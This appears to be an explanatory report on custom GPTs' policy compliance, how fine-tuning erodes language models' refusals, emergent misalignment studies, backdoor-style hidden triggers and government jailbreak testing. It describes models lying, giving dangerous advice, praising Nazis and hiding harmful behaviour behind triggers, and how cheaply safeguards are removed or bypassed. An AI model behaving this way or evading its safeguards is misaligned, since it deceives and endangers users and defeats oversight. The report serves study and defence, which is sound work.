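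Academic GPTs typically failed by doing the whole task, such as writing a complete essay or answering an exam question, even when their stated purpose had nothing to do with coursework. One of the most widely used GPTs in the study, which its developer advertised as a tool for searching and summarising documents, wrote a full university essay on request.

Most of the failing cybersecurity GPTs gave technical guidance when the purpose of the request was unclear, but did not endorse anything illegal. Some of this guidance, for instance, was on monitoring software that network administrators legitimately use. The 7.4% covers spying, phishing and the theft of personal data, but not malicious software in general, because the researchers tested the privacy clause.

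A GPT's popularity was almost unrelated to its compliance. Most of the GPTs had fewer than 1,000 chats and a few had more than 100,000, but the rank correlation between chats and compliance was only 0.07, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly.

### The same requests put to plain ChatGPT

Rodriguez and colleagues sent the same requests to uncustomised ChatGPT, once with GPT-4 and once with GPT-4o, to separate the effect of the developer's instructions from that of the underlying model. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of five requests.

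| Outcome for the same five requests | Compared with GPT-4 | Compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT and base model both failed | 348 | 348 |
| Only the custom GPT failed | 34 | 34 |
| Only the base model failed | 14 | 16 |
| Both passed | 292 | 290 |

The custom GPTs failed 382 of these sets, GPT-4 failed 362 and GPT-4o failed 364. Plain ChatGPT also failed 348 (91%) of the 382 sets that the custom GPTs failed.

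The custom GPTs had failed 77 of the 94 sets that the researchers could not repeat, a much higher proportion than among the rest. If plain ChatGPT had passed all 77, it would have failed only 348 of the 459 sets that the custom GPTs failed, or 76%. So even on the least favourable assumption, most of the failures would have happened without customisation.

The evidence that customisation makes failures more likely is weaker. With GPT-4, there were 34 cases where only the custom GPT failed and 14 where only the base model did. If customisation had no effect, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a hundred comparisons. Customisation therefore probably raises the failure rate, but only by about three percentage points.

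Rodriguez and colleagues write that customisation tends to "amplify" what the base model already does. Their pass-or-fail verdict can't really measure this, because a GPT that fails once gets the same verdict as one that fails five times. They base the claim partly on reading the conversations, in which several romantic GPTs adopted an explicit romantic persona and wrote in highly emotional language. Plain ChatGPT did not do this in response to comparable requests.

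### Whether the developer is to blame

OpenAI's *Service terms* make developers "solely responsible" for their GPT's content and configuration, and for any output based on them. This seems harsh on the developer of the document tool, who advertised nothing related to essays, and plain ChatGPT would very likely have written the same essay. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that developers struggle to comply when the underlying model falls short of the policy.

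Developers could in principle add instructions that make a GPT stricter than the model, but the custom GPTs in the study passed only 14 of the 362 sets that GPT-4 failed. It is unknown how many developers tried. The developer of a document tool, for example, may never have thought to tell it not to write essays.

A developer can still be at fault when a GPT fails in the same way as the base model. The rule on romance restricted what a GPT could be made for. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, describes it as one of the restrictions on the GPT Store, separate from the "universal" prohibitions that applied to all of OpenAI's services. A developer who published a virtual girlfriend broke this rule, even if plain ChatGPT, which the rule did not cover, would have answered affectionate messages in much the same way.

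Whether writing an essay breaks the academic rule also depends on what the essay is for. When plain ChatGPT fails a test of this rule, it mostly means that ChatGPT will write essays, which OpenAI presumably wants it to do.

Rodriguez and colleagues recommend that providers bring base models into line with their policies before releasing them to developers. For romance and coursework, this would be a poor remedy, because it would take ordinary uses away from everyone to stop a few products. The case is stronger for cybersecurity, where the model should refuse some of the requests no matter who is asking, but fewer than one in thirteen GPTs in that group failed. The study is therefore much better evidence that forbidden products reached the store than that the models' refusal training broke down when people asked plainly for something dangerous.

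### How much the 58.7% can bear

A GPT that gave four acceptable answers and one forbidden one counted as a failure. Rodriguez and colleagues chose this standard because they wanted to know whether a GPT can produce prohibited content, not how often it does. The result is therefore the share of GPTs that broke the rules at least once. The share of answers that broke the rules must have been lower, unless every failing GPT failed all five times.

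Suppose that every answer had the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The probability that all five pass is then (1 − *p*)⁵, and a failure rate of 58.7% means that

1 − (1 − *p*)⁵ = 0.587

which gives *p* ≈ 0.16, or about one answer in six. The same calculation gives 54% for the romantic GPTs, about 20% for the academic ones and 1.5% for the cybersecurity ones. These are only illustrations, because answers from one GPT are not independent. A virtual girlfriend that fails the first request will probably fail the second. Without the assumption, the overall result is compatible with anything from 12% of answers, if each failing GPT failed once, to 59%, if each failed every time.

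The judge is another source of uncertainty. Rodriguez and colleagues checked its verdicts against one person's labels for 40 answers, and 39 matched. With so few answers, the true error rate could be well below 1% or as high as about 13%. Under the five-answer standard, a judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable answers would fail about 12% of compliant GPTs. This hardly matters for the romantic GPTs, nearly all of which failed, but the 7.4% for cybersecurity could in principle consist entirely of false alarms. In the comparison with plain ChatGPT, GPT-4o also judged its own answers, so it may have missed faults that a different judge would have caught.

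Before this check, three of the researchers had independently labelled 30 answers, 15 to open requests and 15 to indirect ones. They measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Although all three used the same guidelines, they reached 0.826 on the open requests but only 0.126 on the indirect ones, so they left the indirect requests out of the main study. They also report that in trial runs these requests had not changed the verdict on any GPT that passed the open ones, though it is hard to know how reliable verdicts on indirect requests are when people can't agree on the right ones. OpenAI's own reviewers presumably have the same difficulty.

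The choice of GPTs had a larger effect on the overall violation rate. A search for "girlfriend" in a store that bans romantic companions will mostly find violations, while a search for "code" will mostly find programming assistants, so the rate depends on how many GPTs of each kind the search returned. With equal numbers of romantic, cybersecurity and academic GPTs, it would be about 57%, close to the actual result. If half of the sample had been cybersecurity GPTs and a quarter each romantic and academic, it would have been about 45%, even though each GPT behaved the same way.

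*Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, omits this qualification and gives 58.7% as the share of custom ChatGPT assistants in general that violate OpenAI's policies. It also classifies the findings as harm that has already occurred. But the researchers' own program made the requests, and the study did not track what real users did with the answers.

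Rodriguez and colleagues describe their rates as a lower bound, since longer conversations and more devious requests might expose further failures. This is plausible for the 782 GPTs they tested if OpenAI would read its rules as broadly as they did, which they admit is uncertain. Their rates are not a lower bound for the whole store, where the rate could easily be lower because most GPTs have nothing to do with romance, homework or hacking.

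### Which of the tested rules still apply

OpenAI still has two of the three rules, the bans on academic dishonesty and on attempts to compromise the privacy of others. Its current usage policy has no general ban on romantic companionship, although it forbids sexual role-play involving minors. *We're updating our Usage Policies*, OpenAI's summary of the changes it made in November 2026, does not mention romantic companionship, so OpenAI had probably dropped that rule by October 2025, when it merged its policies into one set.

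The researchers ran the tests before that merger, so they applied a rule that existed at the time. A virtual girlfriend for adults does not by itself violate today's general policy, though OpenAI could still exclude one from the store under its separate listing requirements. Without the romantic GPTs, the overall failure rate would be about 37%, assuming the other two groups were equal in size.

The comparison with the base models is also dated. The last custom GPTs with GPT-4o lost access to it after 3 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

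### What OpenAI removed

Rodriguez and colleagues emailed OpenAI evidence of the violations, including example conversations. OpenAI replied five days later, expressed interest and directed them to a public form for reporting GPTs one at a time, which they considered unworkable for so many. They watched the store for another two weeks, by the end of which seven of the reported GPTs had disappeared. The seven included GPTs that offered sexual guidance to teenagers, simulated romantic partners, helped students cheat or assisted with criminal hacking.

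If the email covered all 459 failing GPTs, OpenAI removed at most 1.5% of them. By contrast, 73% of the GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported after their crawl disappeared within two weeks. OpenAI has not explained the difference, but the GPTs that Shen and colleagues reported openly advertised a forbidden purpose, whereas many of those in the later study had only done what plain ChatGPT does. This contrast can't excuse all of the inaction, since romantic GPTs were also easy to recognise from their pages. When Al-Sibai, a reporter at Futurism, asked about virtual girlfriends in the store, OpenAI told her that it removed violating GPTs "as we see them".

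OpenAI could afford to run such tests itself. The study cost $10.06 in model fees, or about 1.3 cents per GPT. Paying a person British wages to spend five minutes on one GPT would cost an estimated $1.25. At 1.3 cents each, OpenAI could question all of the roughly 755,000 GPTs in Shen and colleagues' last crawl for less than $10,000.

Wrong verdicts would be a bigger problem, because if 12% of GPTs that follow the rules failed, tens of thousands of developers could face an undeserved restriction. According to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, a developer who appeals cannot edit or share the GPT until OpenAI decides or the developer withdraws the appeal. An automatic test of this quality would be useful for choosing which GPTs a person should review, but too unreliable to remove GPTs without that review.

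### The audit of 14,904 GPTs

In a larger audit, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) report that over 95% of custom GPTs lack adequate protection. The group, based at Macquarie University in Sydney, also presented the audit at a peer-reviewed privacy workshop in October 2025, under the title *Unsafe by design?*

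The researchers took a random sample of about 5% from a public dataset of 349,000 GPTs, which someone else had crawled in March 2024. Of the 16,717 GPTs in the sample, 1,813 were no longer accessible, which left 14,904. The researchers then ran seven tests. In one, they tried to make the GPT reveal its developer's hidden instructions. In the others, they tried to make it write material that it should refuse to write, in several cases with a jailbreak. For each test, they recorded whether the GPT complied.

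Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled 14,904 GPTs, but their published counts show that they tested far fewer. They tested only 200 GPTs from each of the store's two catch-all categories, "Other" and "None", and their counts and percentages for the remaining seven categories imply another 4,248. That makes 4,648 in total, or 31% of the sample. The overall results confirm this. In the test with the most failures, for example, the category counts add up to 4,486 failures, which is 96.51% of 4,648 and exactly the rate they report.

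The 400 GPTs tested were also not a random selection from the sample. The two catch-all categories made up 71% of the sample but only 9% of the GPTs tested, and half of the GPTs tested were the most popular in their category. Still, the audit improves on the study by Rodriguez and colleagues by covering about six times as many GPTs and not selecting them for suspicious-looking names.

The greater weakness is that Ogundoyin and colleagues do not state how many tests a GPT had to fail before they no longer considered its protection "adequate". This threshold greatly affects the result, as their counts for the seven named categories show.

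| Standard for a failing GPT | Share of 4,248 GPTs |
|---|---|
| Failed at least one of the seven tests | 99.5% |
| Failed at least two | 98.2% |
| Failed at least six | 33.8% |
| Failed all seven | 2.5% |

So the same conversations can produce a headline figure of 2.5% or 99.5%. The tests also differed greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 6% to 97%, and in the consequences of a failure. For example, about 93% of the GPTs revealed their hidden instructions, but this doesn't give anyone a dangerous text.

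Ogundoyin and colleagues also gave the seven tests to eight OpenAI models without customisation. GPT-4 failed three, GPT-4o mini failed two and the other six failed one each. The researchers conclude that custom GPTs are more vulnerable than base models, which seems to conflict with the finding that plain ChatGPT shared most of the custom GPTs' failures.

The two studies' results differ partly because they tested different things. Rodriguez and colleagues made plain requests, many of them for text that ChatGPT writes every day. The Macquarie group also used jailbreaks, and customisation might weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks more than it changes its response to plain requests. The Macquarie comparison is also less reliable, because it has only one yes-or-no result per model and test, while the other study had 688 matched sets of requests. The Macquarie group identified the model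 behind a custom GPT by asking the GPT, and language models are often wrong about their own version.

One test succeeded against 91% of the custom GPTs and another against 80%, but neither succeeded against any of the eight base models. The cause is probably something the GPTs had in common, such as the version of the model they ran on at the time, or simply having a developer's instructions at all. The GPTs' purposes ranged from education to image-making, so their developers are unlikely to have all weakened the same safeguards by coincidence.

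The audit suggests that developers can make a GPT harder to misuse. Twenty-one GPTs resisted all seven tests. If the test results were independent, chance alone would produce fewer than one such GPT among the 4,648 tested, so these probably differed from the rest. Ogundoyin and colleagues attribute their resistance to protective instructions from the developers. Eleven of the 21 also refused to disclose which model they used, which fits that explanation. But the 21 made up less than half a percent of the total, and few were among the most popular in their categories.

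### Why 0.27%, 58.7% and 95% do not contradict one another

These percentages come from different populations and use different definitions of failure, so they are not competing estimates of how many custom GPTs break the rules.

| Result | GPTs examined | How the researchers chose them | What counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27% (Shen and colleagues) | 755,297 | Store searches for 10,000 common words | The public page advertises a forbidden use, and two reviewers agree |
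| 58.7% (Rodriguez and colleagues) | 782 | Store searches for 15 keywords tied to three rules | At least one of five answers breaks an expanded policy clause |
| Over 95% (Ogundoyin and colleagues) | 4,648 tested, from a sample of 14,904 | Random sample of an older crawl, then a selection by category | The GPT fails an unstated number of seven tests, some of them jailbreaks |

An ordinary recipe assistant, for example, advertises nothing forbidden on its page, so it doesn't count towards the 0.27%, and the 15 keywords probably wouldn't find it. But it could reveal its instructions and be jailbroken, which would put it among the 95%. A study helper that writes whole essays but has an innocent description would also escape the first count, though it would probably fail in the second study. A virtual girlfriend that avoids sexual content would fail in the second study too, but Shen and colleagues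 would not have counted it, because their list of forbidden scenarios included pornography but not romance.

The numbers are also compatible. The 459 GPTs that failed the plain requests would make up only 0.06% of the collection in which Shen and colleagues found the 0.27% rate. Hundreds of GPTs found with suspicious keywords can therefore fail even if the rate of openly forbidden products across the store is very low.

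Researchers still don't know how often an ordinary GPT gives a forbidden answer to a plain request. To find out, they would have to make such requests to a random sample of GPTs from the whole store, repeat them with the base model, and have several people check a few hundred of the verdicts. The questioning itself would cost little. But OpenAI bans unsolicited safety testing and custom GPTs will soon be retired, so outsiders have few chances left to do it.

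## Experiments on customised models and on safeguards

The comparison by Rodriguez and colleagues suggests that building a custom GPT, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, raises the failure rate by only about three percentage points. Fine-tuning, which changes the weights, has had a much larger effect in experiments, sometimes on behaviour unrelated to the training examples.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

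Each example that a developer supplies for fine-tuning consists of a system prompt *s*, a user's message *u* and the answer *a* that the developer wants. Training then looks for a change in the weights, Δθ, that makes those answers as probable as possible. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, express this as finding the Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log *p*(*a*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ, *u*ᵢ; θ + Δθ)

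Here θ stands for the original weights, and *p* is the probability that the changed model gives the wanted answer to example *i*. Less probable answers add more to the sum. With natural logarithms, an answer with a probability of 1% adds 4.6, and one with 50% adds 0.7. Training lowers the sum by adjusting the weights a little after each batch of examples.

The sum covers only the developer's examples. If they are all about train timetables, it does not measure whether the model still refuses to explain how to make a poison. The same weights produce the model's refusals and its answers on every subject, so a change that improves the timetable answers can also weaken a refusal, and nothing in the sum would lead the training process to correct it.

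Qi and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The model may partly forget its earlier safety training, as neural networks often do when they learn something new. The examples may also upset the balance between being helpful and being harmless, since a typical dataset shows an assistant doing whatever the user asks.

The change in the weights can be tiny. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier work in which a single "rank-1" adapter made models behave badly on subjects outside their training examples. A rank-1 adapter is about the simplest change to a table of weights. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, which holds 25 million numbers, specifying the adapter takes only 10,000.

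In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after training on a narrow subject. The change in activity on prompts like those in training overlapped moderately to strongly with the change on unrelated prompts. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have a general effect on the model, even when the developer intends the examples to teach only one subject.

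### RightWingGPT

An experiment from early 2023 suggests that changing a model's opinions cost little. In *Danger in the Machine*, a brief for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2023) first gave ChatGPT 15 tests of political orientation. Its answers were left-leaning on 14 and centrist on one. He then fine-tuned an OpenAI model to lean the other way, using 354 right-leaning answers to political test questions and 224 longer answers. He curated these by hand, drawing partly on conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton, and used another OpenAI model to rephrase the questions and enlarge the set.

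The result, which he called RightWingGPT, consistently gave right-of-centre answers on tests he had not used in training. Everyone he invited to a private demonstration agreed that it leaned right. The computing for trials, training and testing cost less than $300 in total.

RightWingGPT was built from a model related to ChatGPT, not from ChatGPT itself. In February 2023 Rozado described the original model as a member of the GPT-3 family with "a very recent common ancestor to ChatGPT", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023). His March brief places it in the GPT-3.5 family. The experiment therefore does not show that fine-tuning could reverse the political leanings of ChatGPT itself. Rozado later came closer to showing this with left- and right-leaning versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model. The two versions cost about $2,000 in total, according to *How Chatbots became Political*.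 Other researchers retuned language models in both directions with posts from Truth Social and Reddit, as Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes.

Creating RightWingGPT didn't require anyone to defeat a safeguard. OpenAI's current policy forbids political campaigning, but a chatbot with conservative opinions isn't necessarily campaigning. The experiment is better evidence of how cheaply a developer could change a model's outlook than of how easily a developer could make a model dangerous.

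### Refusals that disappear by accident

Qi and colleagues tested the risks of fine-tuning later that year. They wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 categories in the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. They gave these requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and to Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, before and after fine-tuning each model. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

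| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama 2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 10 examples with no toxic content, written to weaken refusals | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions and answers | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

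The starting figures differ because each dataset had its own system prompt. For each dataset, Qi and colleagues used the same prompt before and after training, so the increases cannot be due to a change of prompt.

The first two rows describe deliberate attacks. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's API.

The last two rows matter more for ordinary developers. After one pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the worst kind of answer to about 105 of the 330 requests, up from 18, although nobody had tried to make it less safe. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the categories where safety was weaker. Shen and colleagues also found that fraud and economic harm were among the most common kinds of misuse in the GPT Store.

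It is less clear how far this applies to a typical business. Alpaca and Dolly are broad collections in which the assistant carries out all sorts of instructions, so they may teach compliance more strongly than a few hundred conversations about parcel deliveries would. Larger adjustments per training step and smaller batches generally weakened the safeguards more. GPT-4 judged the responses throughout, although Qi and colleagues checked its judgements against those of human raters.

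Mixing examples of refusals into Alpaca partly remedied this. The share of harmful responses fell from 31.8% to 19.7% with 500 examples and to 22.1% with 1,000. Both are still more than three times the original 5.5%.

### GPT-4o and the insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could also change how a model behaves when nobody asks it for anything harmful, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the training data paired programming requests with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the assistant did not warn them about it. After training on about 6,000 such examples, GPT-4o praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

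The original researchers used two controls. In one, they trained the model on secure answers to the same requests. In the other, they kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in their tests. The second control is more informative because the assistant's answers were the same as in the main experiment, so the flawed code was evidently not enough by itself to cause it. The model also seems to have learned what kind of assistant would give such code to an unsuspecting user.

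The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the best-known rate of misaligned answers, 20%, came from eight questions that the original researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Those questions were also chosen to bring out bad behaviour, so neither rate predicts how often a customer would see it.

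*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* notes that a model with emergent misalignment can still refuse a direct request for something harmful. Testing with Qi and colleagues' 330 requests could therefore fail to detect the problem, so a developer who wants to check a fine-tuned model needs to test for both emergent misalignment and the loss of refusals.

### Why bad code might produce a bad character

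OpenAI researchers reproduced and extended the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025). They trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, while the matching sets of correct advice did not. For example, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, and they are also harder to spot when checking training data by eye.

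Emergent misalignment was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it is unlikely to be just safety training wearing off, which may have happened with Alpaca.

Wang and colleagues propose a different explanation. A model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its initial training text, including villains. A villain would be more likely than a helpful assistant to give the bad answers in the fine-tuning data, so fine-tuning can lower the sum in the formula by making the model more villainous in general. The model then behaves like a villain in other ways, as well as giving bad advice.

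The researchers tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into millions of recurring patterns. One pattern, which they named the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to the speech of morally questionable characters. When they strengthened it in ordinary GPT-4o, the model became misaligned. When they weakened it in the misaligned versions, the bad behaviour largely receded. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the pattern changed the behaviour.

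Later work only partly supports this explanation. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four models with published weights, and strengthening single patterns produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced the patterns to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. Training on text about villains may therefore not be enough to cause misalignment unless the examples also show the assistant acting as a villain. If so, fine-tuning a model on crime novels is less risky than fine-tuning it on customer-service transcripts full of bad advice.

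*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that training on insecure code also weakens the model's ability to keep its characters distinct. The two accounts are compatible, and researchers have not settled how much each contributes.

### How general the effect is, and whether developers can prevent it

In a much larger replication, Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code increased misalignment on all six of their tests, by 23 percentage points for deception. They also trained 12 models with published weights, twice each, and compared versions trained on insecure and secure code. Only two of the 12 showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Emergent misalignment is therefore far from universal, but it may be more of a concern for the large models that companies such as OpenAI provide than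 for small ones.

In these experiments, the models had usually learned the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while preserving at least 90% of what the model had learned. OpenAI's customers could not inspect GPT-4o at enough points during training to do this, but a much lower learning rate removed about three-quarters of the misalignment with little loss of performance on the task.

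Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. Their results with adversarial prompts give some reason to doubt this, because one of the early-stopped models, Qwen3-235B, behaved much like the version that completed training.

Dubiński and colleagues found that several other remedies also often concealed the misalignment instead of removing it. They mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers asked for the answers in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 43%. In another experiment, one-fifth of the training data consisted of poisonous fish recipes and the rest of harmless recipes for other dishes. The resulting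 model answered general questions normally but gave misaligned answers to some questions about fishing and the sea.

Further training on good examples works better. Wang and colleagues reduced misalignment in GPT-4o to 0.1% with about 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used up to 10,000 helpful conversations, after which only 0.41% misalignment remained when the questions resembled code.

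The teaching control from the original experiment was also less harmless than it seemed. When questions were framed as material for a class, GPT-4.1 trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o. The original conclusion therefore holds up better for GPT-4o, the model on which it was based.

These hidden effects could matter in practice because developers usually fine-tune a model for the job it will do. A software firm that trained a coding assistant on its own flawed programs would then use it mainly for code, the setting that brought out the misalignment. A check with general questions could easily miss the problem. Qi and colleagues had already shown that someone could deliberately hide such behaviour from ordinary tests. One of their models gave the worst kind of answer to 4.2% of the test requests, but to 63.3% when the requests contained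 a hidden trigger.

### Who can still fine-tune an OpenAI model

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only those that have used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can train another, and they will lose that option on 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models underneath them. The announcement does not rule out private arrangements with selected customers.

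OpenAI scheduled the removal of fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 23 October 2026, so Qi and colleagues' result now applies to a model that developers can no longer use in fine-tuned form. As of August 2026, the schedule gave no removal date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o or the full-size GPT-4.1, the models in which researchers found emergent misalignment.

Screening training data has been a weak defence. In 2023, OpenAI's screening of uploads stopped none of the 100 openly harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when used as a judge, so OpenAI could have done much better with a stronger filter. But neither GPT-4 nor any other filter they tried flagged the ten examples written to weaken refusals without toxic content. No filter of this type could flag the Alpaca dataset, because it contains nothing harmful.

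The researchers informed OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI may have tightened the screening since. But in work published in April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API on insecure code and on poisonous recipes. Unless they had special permission, the screening let both datasets through.

Closing the service removes these problems for future OpenAI models, but not for models with published weights, which anyone can fine-tune without asking the company that made them.

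### How long safeguards withstand experts

Most developers never fine-tune a model, so their chatbots depend on the safeguards of the model OpenAI supplies. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests such safeguards by trying to break them. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* that, in some of the institute's early tests, four models gave harmful answers to between 90% and 100% of requests when researchers repeated basic attacks five times.

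The UK AI Security Institute published a broader set of results, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Skilled testers measured how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a wide range of forbidden requests. They found one for every system they tested, but the time varied greatly. In tests on biological misuse, this took 10 minutes for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

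The subject of the request made a similar difference. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team (the group that simulates attacks), puts the effort at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

OpenAI has since strengthened its protections against hacking. Its system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the model's risks and safeguards, lists several layers of protection against misuse for cyberattacks, including safety training, conversation monitoring, action against individual users and trust-based access. The card also covers testing by the UK institute and others outside OpenAI.

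The institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, also gives about six hours for what was then the newest ChatGPT. OpenAI updated the safeguards afterwards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI has since released newer models.

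A list of the UK AI Security Institute's red-team publications up to 23 November 2026 includes no newer series of measurements of how long models' refusals last. In September the institute published a test of the newer GPT-6 Astra, but it covered attacks that the model carried out without permission in simulations, not how long it kept refusing.

### What a time of six hours means

These times measure how much work a specialist needs to find a weakness in one system. An ordinary user would probably need much longer, and most would give up. A user who tries for hours might also lose their account, a risk that testers working with the provider presumably don't face.

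Using a jailbreak can take far less time than finding one. The system that was jailbroken in 10 minutes was vulnerable to a jailbreak that was already public. If an expert spent seven hours finding a jailbreak and then published it, thousands of people could in principle start using it within minutes and continue until the provider noticed and repaired the weakness. Automation could also shorten the search. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated method of finding universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems.

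The tests also don't measure how often people succeed in everyday use. "Every system tested" means that experts found at least one way through each system, not that every attempt works. To estimate the success rate among ordinary users or developers, researchers would need records of real attempts, including failed ones, which only the provider has.

A result for one subject is also weak evidence about another. The institute found that even within a single category of misuse, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. Filters can have similar gaps. In January 2023 Rozado ran thousands of insulting sentences through OpenAI's moderation system and found that it flagged the same insult more often when it was aimed at women than at men, and more often for liberals than for conservatives. OpenAI withdrew that generation of its moderation models in October 2025, so this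 bias may be gone, but the test shows why one good score for "hate speech" would not establish that a filter works equally well for every group.

Newer models are not automatically safer. In data from a public competition, the institute found almost no relation between a model's ability and its resistance to attack, with differences in ability accounting for about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes better protection mainly to the effort companies put into safeguards.

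### The price of stronger filters

Part of that effort goes into classifiers, which screen messages and answers. The institute credits Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, along with better safety training such as OpenAI's "deliberative alignment", with some of the progress against biological misuse. Classifiers can catch a forbidden answer that the main model failed to refuse, but they use computing power on every message, including the vast majority that are harmless.

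Safeguards also block some legitimate requests. Suppose that one message in 10,000 seeks help with a biological weapon, and that a classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would block 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked messages would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare form of misuse. If a provider lowers the classifier's threshold to catch more attackers, it will also block more legitimate users, such as students and doctors.

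The institute suggests that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to protect without blocking useful work, which helps explain why protection is so uneven. Very few people need detailed help with a pathogen, but security professionals routinely ask about hacking, and almost any sales letter partly resembles a fraudulent one. A developer who builds a chatbot for a narrow purpose could reasonably use a stricter filter than OpenAI can. A children's tutor, for instance, would still be useful if it refused every question about chemicals.

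### Whether "easy to bypass" is still accurate

The model was never trained to refuse some requests, such as writing an essay that a student will hand in, so there is no safeguard to bypass. Most of the violations that custom GPTs inherit from plain ChatGPT involve such requests.

Safeguards still seem easy to bypass for many of the requests that models do refuse. Experts needed only minutes to obtain harmful content outside the best-protected subjects, and in the institute's latest tests some systems were still vulnerable to simple, widely available jailbreaks. In early 2025, 93% of the GPTs that Su and colleagues tested complied with a scripted jailbreak that anyone could have copied, without being an expert.

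The description no longer fits biological misuse on the best-defended systems, or hacking on GPT-5.5, where specialists needed five to seven hours to succeed. That much work would deter a casual user but not a determined group, so the institute values safeguards for the delay they cause, which gives others time to prepare. Less protected developer access may not provide even that delay. The institute warns that access to fine-tuning, or to a version without some of the safeguards, can open weaknesses that are hard to repair.

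## Field tests of toys built on chat models

Toy companies have built teddy bears, plush dinosaurs and small robots that use OpenAI's models. The toy sends a child's speech over the internet to a language model and plays the model's reply through a speaker. As the developer, the toy company typically buys access through the API, so the check that OpenAI runs before a GPT enters its store doesn't apply. Consumer groups have tested the finished toys, including any protections the toy company added. These tests are closer to what a family buys than experiments on the model alone, but they cover only a handful of products.

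### The toys that PIRG bought

The best-known case is Kumma, a teddy bear from the company FoloToy. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought Kumma and three other toys to test for its annual safety report, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, November 2025). The results cover only three toys because the fourth, the $97 Robot MINI, could not hold an internet connection long enough to be tested.

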